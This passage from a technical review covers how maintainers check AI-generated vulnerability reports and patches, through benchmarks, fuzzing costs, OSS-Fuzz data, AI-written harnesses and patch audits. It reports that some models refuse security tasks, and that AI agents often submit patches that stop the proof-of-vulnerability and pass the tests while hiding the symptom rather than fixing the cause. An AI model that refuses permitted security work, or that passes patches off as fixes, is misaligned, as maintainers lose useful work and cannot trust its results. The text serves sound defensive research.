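All these tests use old bugs, which a model may have seen in its training data. Shi and colleagues compared bugs disclosed before and after the models' training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well on both. GPT-5.2 scored 13% on the newer bugs and 22% on the older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) reduces the problem by drawing its tasks from vulnerabilities collected after CyberGym's.

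Attempts on CyberBench have also become cheap. Meta's Wonder led in November with 80.4% at $3.66 per task, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at 5 cents. Vals AI counts a refusal to work on security tasks as a failure, so the scores of some models understate their ability. A maintainer whose model refuses can't use that ability either. *ExploitGym* (2026) already tests the next step, in which agents start with a working PoV and have to turn it into an attack.

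These results matter for checking because maintainers can use the same models as the people who send the reports. They can have a model try to reproduce a claim before anyone reads it, and as model prices fall, so does the cost of both generating claims and trying to reproduce them. If the attempt succeeds, the maintainer has a PoV, and the claim is as easy to confirm as one that came with evidence.

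If it fails, the claim is still open, but it has become less likely. Let $t$ be the share of incoming reports that are true, and $p$ the chance that the agent reproduces a true one. Assuming that the agent never "reproduces" a false report, the chance that a report is true after a failed attempt is

$$\frac{t(1-p)}{t(1-p)+(1-t)}.$$

Suppose half of picread's reports are true. If an agent reproduces 18% of true bugs, as in mid-2025, a report it fails to reproduce still has a 45% chance of being true, so the maintainer has learned almost nothing. If the agent reproduces 90%, the chance drops to 9%, and it becomes reasonable to set the report aside. But if nine in ten reports are true, which is close to the rate among the Mythos Preview findings that Anthropic had assessed, a report that the better agent fails to reproduce still has a 47% chance of being true. As reports become more accurate,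 a failed attempt becomes a weaker reason to reject one. The real chance is higher than the formula suggests if reports are vaguer than CyberGym's descriptions, because agents will then fail to reproduce more of the true ones.

### Bugs that do not crash

These benchmarks all concern bugs that crash a program or set off a sanitizer. Shi and colleagues note that logic errors, injection attacks, concurrency bugs and web security problems do not trigger sanitizer crashes in their setup and need other oracles. Vals AI also excludes web applications and identity systems. The rise from 18% to over 90% therefore does not measure how well agents can confirm reports of such bugs.

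Some of them already have general oracles. AIxCC's Java bugs included path traversal, in which a crafted file name makes a program read or write outside its own folder, and command injection, in which an attacker's input becomes a command the computer runs. A detector can watch the functions that open files or start commands, and report an error when outside input reaches one in a dangerous form. It works on many programs because almost none should let a stranger choose which commands to run.

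Permission errors rarely have such a general rule. Suppose a photo-sharing site uses picread, and someone reports that changing 1041 to 1042 in the web address shows another user's picture. The maintainer can repeat the request and see the picture every time. But this is a bug only if picture 1042 is private, and neither the picture nor the server's reply contains that information.

If the developers know the rule, they can turn it into an oracle with two test accounts. One account uploads a private picture, the other requests it, and the test fails if the server sends it. The test takes seconds to run, and the developers can reuse it for later reports about private pictures. They need further tests for shared links, deleted accounts and administrators, and someone has to decide what the site should do in each case. A model can suggest the rules from the documentation, but if it wrongly assumes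 that public albums are private, a test based on that rule will report a bug that does not exist every time it runs.

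## What fuzzing can check, and what more of it costs

Fuzzing produces PoVs without needing a bug report. When it runs for months and finds nothing, maintainers often take that as evidence that the code is sound. A PoV found by fuzzing takes about as little effort to confirm as any other, but the effort needed to gain confidence from a search that finds nothing grows quickly.

### The fuzzing loop

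Most fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which parts of the program each input reaches and use the record to decide what to try next. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, describe the approach as evolutionary, since the inputs that perform well become the parents of later ones. The fuzzer starts with a few sample files, known as seeds. These form the corpus, the collection of inputs worth building on. It then repeats five steps:

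1. Pick an input from the corpus.
2. Mutate a copy of it, for instance by flipping bits, overwriting a number or duplicating some bytes.
3. Run the harness on the copy and record which branches of the code it reached.
4. If the sanitizer reports an error, save the copy as a PoV.
5. If the copy reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus.

Step 5 makes the search far faster than blind guessing. Suppose the seed for picread is an image without a caption, one mutation in 10,000 creates a short caption, and one in 100 mutations of a captioned image raises the length above 64. Without step 5, both changes have to occur in the same copy, which takes about a million runs. With it, the fuzzer keeps the image with the short caption and mutates that, so it needs about 10,100 runs, plus any runs on other files in the corpus.

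Coverage is a rough guide, though. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* includes an example of a web server that divides by zero only if a request field equals 4,312. The fuzzer ran the faulty function 1,910 times without hitting that value. The line had already run, so coverage did not guide the fuzzer toward trying other values. Some fuzzers can also track variables' values, but doing this for every variable creates too many cases to explore.

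### Why the next bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that running the same fuzzer on twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, with each additional bug multiplying the number needed.

The explanation is that some bugs are much rarer than others. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a random input from the fuzzer triggers bug $i$, and let there be $S$ bugs in total. After $n$ inputs, the expected number of bugs found is

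$$S(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

Each term stays close to 0 until $n$ approaches $1/p_i$, then rises toward 1. Suppose picread has five bugs, each ten times rarer than the one before, and a fuzzer runs it 1,000 times a second (hundreds or thousands is typical) on a processor core that rents for 5 cents an hour.

| Inputs that trigger the bug | Average time to find it on one core | Cost |
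|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2.8 hours | $0.14 |
| 1 in 100 million | 28 hours | $1.40 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 12 days | $14 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 116 days | $139 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 3.2 years | $1,389 |

A hundred cores would find the last bug in 12 days for the same $1,389. A sixth bug, ten times rarer again, would cost about $13,900. Cheaper computing helps little. If the price per core halves, the same budget buys twice as many inputs, which in this example finds about 0.3 more bugs.

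Böhme and Falk based the law on more than four years of processor time, spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. They simulated thousands of machines by compressing the timestamps of single-machine campaigns, which assumes that machines share every discovery instantly. Real machines don't, so the number needed in practice rises even faster. The law also depends on some bugs being much rarer than others. If all the bugs in picread were equally rare, a modest increase in machines would find most of them.

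Under this law, whoever fuzzes first has an advantage. Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It then fuzzes for a month on 2.5 million machines and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. This protection disappears if the attacker has a better fuzzer.

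The same mathematics limits what a clean result can show. If each random input has probability $p$ of triggering a bug, the chance that $n$ inputs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, which is below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. A billion runs without a crash, which cost $14 at the prices above, therefore rule out with 95% confidence any bug that more than about three in a billion of the fuzzer's inputs would trigger. Ruling out bugs ten times rarer costs ten times as much. The calculation assumes that $p$ stays constant, which is only roughly true for a coverage-guided fuzzer. An attacker who reads the source code can also build a file specifically to trigger a bug, so a bug that the fuzzer is extremely unlikely to find may be easy for the attacker to trigger.

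### An ordinary fuzzer on the AIxCC bugs

After AIxCC's final, Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the 63 planted bugs a standard fuzzer could find without a language model. They ran each harness for up to six hours on 16 cores sharing one corpus, and repeated the whole experiment for a total of three runs. The fuzzer found 34 bugs in at least one run, using 8,906 core-hours. At an assumed but plausible cloud price of 5 cents per core-hour, this comes to $445, or $13 per bug.

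That price comes from a laboratory test in which Zhang and colleagues fuzzed only the harnesses they knew could reach a planted bug, and stopped early if the fuzzer had found every bug they expected. Someone who didn't know where the bugs were would have to fuzz all 301 harnesses in the contest's code. Fuzzing each one three times, for the full six hours each time, would take about 86,700 core-hours and cost $4,300, or $127 for each of the 34 bugs. That is still well below the $1,400 per bug that Trail of Bits spent on its complete system, although that money also paid for patches.

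The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 bugs in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs in the contest often expected inputs with a strict structure, such as XML documents, and random changes usually break that structure, so the input never reaches the faulty code. The Java programs also had poorer seeds, and many of their bugs were timeouts or memory exhaustion, which fuzzers handle badly. The organisers had deliberately planted some easy bugs in the C programs to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

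The seven teams' systems found 22 bugs that the fuzzer had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to language models. Nearly every system already included a parallel fuzzer, and one that added only inputs from language models found several of the 22. Fifteen of the bugs were in challenges that covered a recent code change, which showed the model roughly where to look. The model could then infer from the code what the input had to contain.

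Some inputs had to be valid PDFs or spreadsheets with the harmful part inside. Others had to survive a transformation such as decompression or URL decoding before reaching the bug. The teams usually had the model write a short Python script to build the input, because a script can calculate lengths and compress data exactly. Neither the fuzzer nor any team succeeded on seven of the bugs. Two of these, in curl, required calculations such as AES encryption, which the models kept getting wrong.

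### Whether AI-written inputs escape the law

Suppose every picread file ended with a four-byte checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file, and picread rejected any file whose checksum was wrong. A randomly altered file would have about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. At 1,000 runs a second, it would take 50 days and $60 to get one altered file past the check. A language model that has read the code can write a script that adds the correct checksum to every altered file.

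The script makes every bug behind the checksum billions of times easier to reach. Böhme and Falk's law takes the chances $p_i$ as given, so it doesn't cover tools that raise them. In a comment included in their paper, the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann made the same point about better mutation methods, which he thought could reduce the computing needed by orders of magnitude.

But the law probably applies again once the model is in place. Some of the remaining bugs will be easy for that model's scripts to trigger and others very hard, and more runs of the same model will find the easy ones first. This is an inference from the formula, because Böhme and Falk collected their data before language models wrote inputs. If it is right, lower prices for an existing model will help find only a few more bugs, while a stronger model can make a whole group of them findable at once.

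Kilian and Ingram (2026), writing for Google in *From Finding to Fixing*, argue that continuous scanning with the strongest models is too expensive for most projects and that ordinary fuzzing is still necessary. The $10,000 that Carlini and colleagues spent on scanning FFmpeg would have paid for about 23 years of fuzzing on one core. But fuzzers had already run on FFmpeg for years without finding the 16-year-old bug, so another 23 core-years would probably have added little. For code that nobody has fuzzed, the first few dollars of fuzzing are probably better value than scanning with a model.

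### What OSS-Fuzz has found since 2016

OSS-Fuzz, which Google started in 2016, shows how fuzzing performs over years on changing code. By 2020 it had found about 11,000 bugs in over 160 projects. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues later analysed 23,907 bugs from 316 projects. By May 2025, according to Görz and colleagues, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. It was fuzzing 1,320 projects by August 2025.

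OSS-Fuzz had found about 10,000 vulnerabilities by 2023, so it was adding perhaps 1,500 a year. Anthropic disclosed more than three times that number from its scans up to November 2026. The counts are not strictly comparable, because OSS-Fuzz has already reproduced a crash for each bug it reports.

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. In 36% of the projects, the first session found a bug. The share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then settled at around 2.2%.

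Böhme and Falk's law predicts the steep early drop, but by itself it also predicts that the rate will keep falling. New code probably keeps the rate up. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OSS-Fuzz in which 77% of the bugs came from recent changes. Continuous fuzzing checks each day's changes soon after developers make them, which a single long campaign can't do.

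Even so, many bugs stay hidden for a long time. Kato and colleagues report an earlier finding that the median bug took 324 days to go from introduction to fix, but only two days to fix once OSS-Fuzz had detected it. They also mention a study in which OSS-Fuzz found most regressions (bugs introduced by a code change) within a week. The two results probably cover different sets of bugs, since some bugs were in the code long before anyone fuzzed it.

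Kato and colleagues tried to shorten the delay by predicting which days' changes were risky and fuzzing those more. In 15 projects, developers had introduced a vulnerability on only 2.3% of days. In a simulation, their best method used 92 additional sessions for each vulnerability it detected, compared with 172 for a simple rule that made no predictions. This reduction of roughly half is useful but small compared with the differences in the table above.

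Across all the projects that Shirai and colleagues studied, median coverage (the share of code lines that the fuzzers reached) rose steadily with the number of sessions. Within a typical project, however, coverage had almost no relationship to the number of sessions. In mbedtls, an encryption library, coverage fell almost continuously because developers kept adding code while the fuzzers kept running the same number of lines.

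Harnesses can also stop working without anyone noticing. Görz and colleagues followed 342 C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2024 and found that coverage held up surprisingly well on average, but about 5% of fuzz targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. At the end of 2022, the part of curl's fuzzing setup that used the encryption library OpenSSL stopped building. Other targets still ran, so nothing looked broken, and curl's fuzzing was largely ineffective for about a year until its developers repaired it in early 2024.

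Some code never gets fuzzed. In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for seven years. GStreamer had only two fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. The PDF library Poppler had respectable coverage of about 60%, but Ubuntu's document viewer also relied on a library for DjVu, an older document format. OSS-Fuzz didn't include that library, which contained a critical vulnerability.

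Fuzzers miss other bugs even with excellent coverage. One in the XML library libxml2 needs an input larger than two gigabytes, but the popular fuzzer AFL limits inputs to one megabyte by default. A bug in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers usually allow each input only a few milliseconds. For these bugs, GitHub recommends reading the code by hand or using static analysis, which examines code without running it.

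### Harnesses written by AI

Writing a harness takes knowledge of the library, and Görz and colleagues found that people still wrote and maintained most harnesses. Google began using language models to write them in August 2023. The model drafts a harness, tries to compile it, and uses the error messages to correct it. Later versions of the system also run the harness, fix obvious mistakes and sort the resulting crashes.

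By January 2024, this had increased coverage in 160 OSS-Fuzz projects. In November 2024 Google reported gains in 272 projects, with more than 370,000 newly covered lines and 26 new vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and the existing harnesses could not reach it. Another was in cJSON, a library for the JSON data format, in a function that already had a human-written harness, but the new harness called the function differently.

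These results fit the formula for $S(n)$. A bug in code that no harness calls has $p_i = 0, so adding machines will not find it. A new harness can raise $p_i$ above zero, and the fuzzer then starts at the early part of the curve for that code, where new bugs take little computing time to find. Görz and colleagues found the same pattern after ordinary harness updates, when a burst of new bugs usually appeared within days.

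FuzzingBrain (2026), a team from the AIxCC final, generated 472 harnesses in two weeks for 58 libraries in and around Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and reported 30 vulnerabilities found with them. Writing harnesses used to limit how much code anyone could fuzz. Now that they can be generated in bulk, mistakes in them matter more.

### False crashes from faulty harnesses

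A sanitizer's report doesn't show whether the library or the harness caused a memory error. Suppose a model writes a harness for picread that passes along the fuzzer's block of bytes but overstates its size by one byte. The decoder uses that size and reads past the end of the block. The sanitizer then reports an overflow inside picread, even though the bug is in the harness. Rerunning the input produces the same report, so it doesn't expose the mistake.

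FuzzingBrain checks the source code of every harness against four principles, which Sheng, Trizna and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, set out formally. In terms of picread, they are:

- **The harness itself has no bugs.** The wrong size above breaks this rule.
- **It calls the library's functions in the order the library expects.** A harness that asks for the caption after closing the image will read memory that picread has rightly released.
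- **It goes through functions that outside data can reach.** Calling the internal copying routine directly breaks this rule, as in the earlier example of a false positive.
- **It starts from a function worth attacking.** A harness that only asks picread for its version number will never crash. It produces a false sense of safety instead of a false alarm.

To test whether the principles identified real faults, FuzzingBrain audited 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects. It found 53 violations and sent the maintainers a correction for each. By the time the team published its results, the maintainers had accepted or confirmed 45. Fourteen of the 53 violations would have produced false crash reports. Repairing the harnesses also revealed two bugs in the libraries themselves that the broken harnesses had hidden, one of which had been in OpenSSL for 25 years.

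A working harness still produces far more crashes than bugs. According to FuzzingBrain, one harness left running overnight can return 24,000 crashing inputs, most with the same cause. The team filters crashes in three stages before it reports any. First, it applies the four principles again to the code that the crash passed through. It then reproduces the crash twice, once with the harness and once through the library's public functions, as an ordinary program would call them. Finally, it checks the crash against the library's documentation, which may state, for example, that callers are responsible for checking a size.

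Of the 82 crashes in the Chromium campaign, FuzzingBrain dropped 52 at these stages and reported 30. Maintainers had accepted 16 of the 30, rejected three as false and not yet decided on 11. So between 16 and 27 of the 82 crashes (20% to 33%) were bugs that maintainers would accept as new. The rest were not all outright false, because some of the 52 dropped crashes were duplicates or did not recur reliably.

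The team puts its false-positive rate at under 5% across all its work. The Chromium figures look worse, since maintainers had rejected three of the 19 reports they had decided on (16%), although 19 is a small sample. Those rejections are also hard to reconcile with the total of 103 reports that FuzzingBrain lists, because the 70 that maintainers had confirmed and the 33 still in progress already add up to 103.

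Kilian and Ingram claim a "near-zero false positive rate" for OSS-Fuzz but give no count. FuzzingBrain's audit makes this plausible for established harnesses, since only 14 of 586 (2.4%) would have caused false crashes. The audit doesn't establish the rate for reports, because one faulty harness can generate many false ones. About 23% of the 72,660 OSS-Fuzz reports that Shirai and colleagues collected were not marked "fixed", including open reports and crashes that nobody could reproduce. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that unreproducible bugs were more frequent in Go programs and rare in Rust programs.

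Google's claim also describes harnesses that maintainers have had time to correct, some over several years, so it shouldn't be applied to a harness that a model has just written. A maintainer who receives a crash from a new harness has to check the harness as well as the library. The easiest way is FuzzingBrain's second reproduction, which for picread means saving the crashing input as an image file and opening it with an ordinary program that uses the library. If the sanitizer reports the same overflow there, the harness did not cause it.

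## Checking a patch

Once a crash reproduces in an ordinary program, the maintainer knows that picread has a bug. The patch that comes with the report is harder to confirm because it must work on every input, and no check short of a formal proof covers them all. Maintainers and AI repair systems therefore run a series of checks, starting with the ones that need the least computation, and discard a patch as soon as it fails one. According to Zhang and colleagues, all seven AIxCC finalists rebuilt the patched program and ran the PoV on it, and six also ran the project's own tests. Three asked a language model to judge the patch, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program.

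### Building, replaying the PoV and running the tests

The build rejects patches that are not valid code. Few of these reach a maintainer, because the agent reads the compiler's error message and tries again. Replaying the PoV needs more care. If the patched picread doesn't build or the harness times out, the sanitizer reports nothing, and a script that checks only for a sanitizer report will record the bug as fixed. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that avoids this by recording each replay as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and counting only "blocked" in the patch's favour.

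The system in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a control. The PoV has to crash the original program, stop crashing it after the patch, and crash it again once the system removes the patch. All 23 of the system's patches passed. The test shows that a patch stops that one input from crashing the program, but a patch can do that without fixing the cause of the bug.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it failed to do this for some calls, so the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have.

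The crash happened in the virtual machine, so an AI agent added a check there that the value was a list. The PoV stopped working, but the compiler still produced the faulty instructions. Other functions that read their arguments the same way could still crash. If the first argument happened to be a list, the virtual machine treated it as the complete set of arguments and computed a wrong answer without reporting an error.

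This kind of patch is common. On an older benchmark of 300 bugs, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped the PoV in 97.3% of tasks using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of its patches changed a function listed in the crash report. Developers had fixed 92 of the bugs without changing any function in the crash report, but 64% of the agent's patches for those bugs still changed one. Agents may also have produced some fixes from memory, since about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents were nearly identical to the developers' own.

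The project's tests catch patches that break behavior they cover, but they often don't cover the code around the bug. *PatchIsland* mentions patches that stop a crash by removing a critical function, and the tests will still pass if none of them calls that function. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) points out that a security patch must also leave the program's other protections intact, which tests written for ordinary features seldom check.

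### Fuzzing the patched program

Fuzzing would soon expose the flaw in the picread patch from earlier, which rejects lengths above 64 but accepts −1. Suppose the length occupies two bytes and the fuzzer starts from the image with the 200-byte caption. Half of all two-byte values represent negative numbers, so about half the mutations that overwrite the length at random will make the patched program overflow.

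Other wrong patches are harder to catch because they stop the original PoV but not related inputs that trigger the same bug. Shen and colleagues collected 213 bugs in C and C++ programs and ran two kinds of fuzzer on each vulnerable program for ten minutes. A fuzzer that started from the PoV and stayed close to its path through the code found a median of 33 further inputs that triggered the same bug, while an ordinary fuzzer found four. The researchers then replayed these inputs on programs that AI agents had patched. The best three agents stopped the original PoV in over 97% of tasks, but stopped all the related inputs in only 76% to 82%. About one in five of these agents' patches that stopped the PoV therefore failed on at least one related input.

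Twenty minutes of fuzzing on one core costs less than 2 cents at the prices used earlier, which makes it the best value of all the checks. The failure rate is probably lower for typical bugs, because Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause is far from the crash.

A patch that makes picread ignore every caption also passes fuzzing, because the program never crashes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes PoV replay, tests and fuzzing as complete but not sound, meaning they accept every correct patch but also some wrong ones.

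### The AIxCC patch audit

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a patch is wrong even though the program builds, the PoV stops working and the tests pass. They gave two AI agents the PoV and sanitizer report for each of the 63 bugs planted in the AIxCC final. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval is a deliberately simple agent that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if it fails. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the organisers created the bugs. Each agent ran three times on every bug, and two people reviewed by hand the patches that passed all three checks.

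| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 53 | 57 |
| Of these, bugs with no correct patch | 20 (37.7%) | 26 (45.6%) |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 33 | 31 |
| Model fees | $119.53 | $221.69 |
| Manual review | one person-week | one person-week |

The percentages are shares of bugs, and a bug counts as correctly patched if any of the three runs produced a correct patch. A maintainer who ran an agent once and accepted the first plausible patch would therefore probably get a wrong patch more often than the table suggests.

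The model fees for both agents came to $341, or about $3 for each of the 110 plausible results (53 plus 57). Review took two 40-hour person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per result. At $100 an hour, checking a result would cost $73, more than 20 times as much as generating it. If model fees fell to zero, the cost of a reviewed result would drop only from $76 to $73.

The 45 minutes is a rough figure. Each result may include up to three plausible patches, one from each run, so the reviewers may have spent only about 15 minutes on each patch. But they had the organisers' data on the planted bugs, which a maintainer with a new report does not have.

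### How accurate the finalists' patches were

The contest's own accuracy figures for patches range much more widely:

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23.3% |

These figures and the audit measure different things. The organisers tested each patch against the PoVs from all seven teams and some of their own. They counted a patch as inaccurate if it did not build, did not fix a bug, or fixed only bugs that the team's other patches already covered. They excluded patches that failed the project's tests from the calculation, because teams might not have had all the tests and a project's own automated testing would catch such patches anyway.

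The three teams with the lowest accuracy were the only ones that submitted patches for bugs they had no PoV for. About 28% of their combined patches were accurate, compared with 84% for the other four teams. But only those four used patches to recognise duplicate PoVs, so they submitted fewer redundant patches. The figures don't show how much each practice contributed to the difference in accuracy.

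Zhang and colleagues add that the scores reflect strategy and breakdowns as well as ability. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped working partway through the contest, and a fault in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission system held back its patches. Shellphish's perfect record is based on only 11 patches.

### Five ways a plausible patch goes wrong

In early 2026, members of Team Atlanta gave the same 63 bugs to ten combinations of newer models and agents. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combinations patched about 45 bugs correctly, and about 20% of their plausible patches were wrong. The weakest patched about 36 correctly, with about 40% wrong. The automatic checks were the same as in the original audit, so the improvement came from better agents. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the 2026 agents had one run per bug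 and the earlier ones had three.

The team reviewed all 630 results by hand and found 145 plausible but wrong patches across 34 of the 63 bugs. It sorted the wrong patches into five kinds, and some belong to more than one.

| What went wrong | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patch changes what the program normally does | 55 | Agents added a correct check for a missing value, but also made the function return early and skip later work |
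| The patch hides the symptom | 38 | Agents reset an invalid pointer where the program crashed, instead of setting it correctly in the shared function that should have done so |
| The new check is too weak | 28 | Agents limited how much memory a file could request, but the limit still allowed huge requests |
| The patch relies on the wrong function or type | 15 | In Wireshark, agents kept using a length that the attacker controls to size a memory operation |
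| The patch uses the wrong kind of defence | 15 | In the logging library Log4j, agents allowed remote lookups over certain protocols when they should have disabled the lookups |

The reviewers could not agree on four other patches. Some developers would probably have accepted them.

Audits of other tools have found similar error rates. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a repair tool that produced 51 plausible patches. Manual review found 34 of them acceptable, while the remaining third broke something the program was supposed to do. Only 17 patches behaved the same as the developers' own fixes.

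### Asking a second model

A model can read a patch for a small fraction of what 45 minutes of a reviewer's time costs. The systems of Team Atlanta, FuzzingBrain and Shellphish all used a model to judge whether some or all of their patches fixed the bug. The systems' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%, and Zhang and colleagues did not test them with individual components switched off, so the contest doesn't show whether judging by models helped.

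*SecProbe* (2026) used AI judges to decide which patches an expert needed to see. Two judges compared each of 353 patches with a known correct one and scored it from 0 to 100. If their scores differed by more than 20 points, the patch went to an expert. The expert reviewed 41 patches (11.6%) and found 29 of them incomplete. The expert rejected 8 of the 100 patches that had passed the tests.

This arrangement saves most of the expert's time but relies on the judges not making the same mistake. The expert appears to have seen only patches that the judges disagreed on, and if so, the 8% is a minimum. Team Atlanta's results suggest that shared mistakes are common, since many agents trusted the same attacker-controlled length in Wireshark, and many chose the same wrong defence in Log4j. A judge built on a similar model may well make the same mistake and approve such a patch. The judges also had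 a correct patch to compare with, which does not exist for a new bug.

Choosing between patches seems to be easier for a model than approving one. Team Atlanta gave a model several plausible patches for the same bug, warned it that any of them might be wrong, and asked it to pick the best. On bugs where at least one candidate was wrong, its choices were correct at least as often as the patches of any single agent. Three candidates were usually enough. The team suggests that a patch with redundant checks or a convoluted approach stands out next to a cleaner one. But the model must pick one, so if every candidate is wrong, it returns a wrong patch.

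### Asking a person

An expert who reconstructs the cause of a bug from the crash report can usually judge a patch reliably, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, but the backlog is too large for experts to do this for every bug. People also make mistakes. *Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study in which about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% did not fully fix the vulnerability, and 5% introduced a new one.

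Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a defective fix in plexus-utils, a library used by the Java build tool Maven. When the library unpacked an archive, a file with a name like `../escape.txt` could end up outside the intended folder. In 2016, the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's path. The check stopped the reported attack, but it compared only characters, so if the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also passed. The developers fixed this in 2025, more than nine years later, by adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before the comparison.

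Maintainers also reject patches that pass every test. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches for ordinary bugs and feature requests, without telling them who had written each patch. As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a single maintainer's verdict is a noisy check. Even after METR adjusted for this noise, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

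That half overestimates how many patch claims were false, because some patches were rejected for style or for breaking the project's coding standards, which does not make a patch incorrect. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not revise their patches after receiving comments, as a human contributor would. But a maintainer has to read a badly written patch before rejecting it, so these patches add to the work of checking even if they are correct.

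### CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz

Google is now running the full series of checks on real projects. On 29 July 2026, Kilian and Ingram announced that OSS-Fuzz would use CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind, to write patches for the bugs it finds. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, it sends the crash details and relevant source code to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a fix.

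Google tests each patch in an isolated environment to confirm that it compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. A Google engineer reviews it before the maintainers see it. Kilian and Ingram call this review a temporary measure for the beta phase. The system withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code, and other projects can opt out.

The three checks that Google names let through wrong patches for about four in ten bugs in the AIxCC audit. CodeMender also uses validation techniques that the announcement does not specify, and it is probably better than the agents in the 2025 audit. The announcement does not include the share of patches that the engineers reject. If Google ends its review while that share is still high, maintainers will have to find the wrong patches themselves, and many of them already receive more AI-written patches than they want.

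### How far stronger automatic checks go

Supporters of automation can reply that most of the evidence above concerns weak checks, which replay one PoV and run old tests. A machine can also collect many PoVs for the same bug and compare the patched program's output with the old program's on files that the old program handled without an error.

Suppose picread's tests include no images with captions, and its specification requires an error for captions longer than 64 bytes. Four possible patches would fare as follows.

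| Patch | PoV replay | Tests | Fuzzing | Same output as before on good files | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses lengths above 64 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| Ignores every caption | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| Cuts long captions off at 64 bytes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| Refuses lengths below 0 or above 64 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |

The two stronger checks catch different mistakes, so it's worth running both. But the last two patches get identical results, and only the specification distinguishes them. If someone turns that line of the specification into a test, the machine will reject the third patch too.

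In Shen and colleagues' study of real bugs, patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoV in 97% of the 213 tasks and all the related inputs in 82%. In 59%, the patched program also behaved correctly on harmless inputs and passed the tests. Across 11 agents, replaying only the original PoV overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

To compare behaviour, however, Shen and colleagues used a reference patch for every bug, which they had checked and corrected by hand. They compared each AI patch with the reference instead of the old program because a correct fix can change what a program does on inputs that never crashed it. For example, the old mruby sometimes gave wrong answers without crashing, and a correct fix has to change those answers. A maintainer with a new bug has no reference patch. Comparing with the old program would flag the correct mruby fix as a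 change in behaviour, and a person would have to decide whether the change was intended.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked the results of a stricter set of tests on 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework, all of which had passed a benchmark's original tests. Of the 60 patches that the stricter tests rejected, eight were correct. Seven of these failed because the tests required a detail of the official fix that the bug report never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function, and the eighth failed because the test itself was broken. Three of the 30 patches that passed the stricter tests were wrong.

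Collecting more PoVs doesn't require a reference patch. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' system, one AI agent writes a PoV and another patches the program. The first agent then looks for a different input that exploits the same vulnerability in the patched program. Every later patch must also block each input that succeeds. A separate program runs all the PoVs, so neither agent decides whether it has succeeded.

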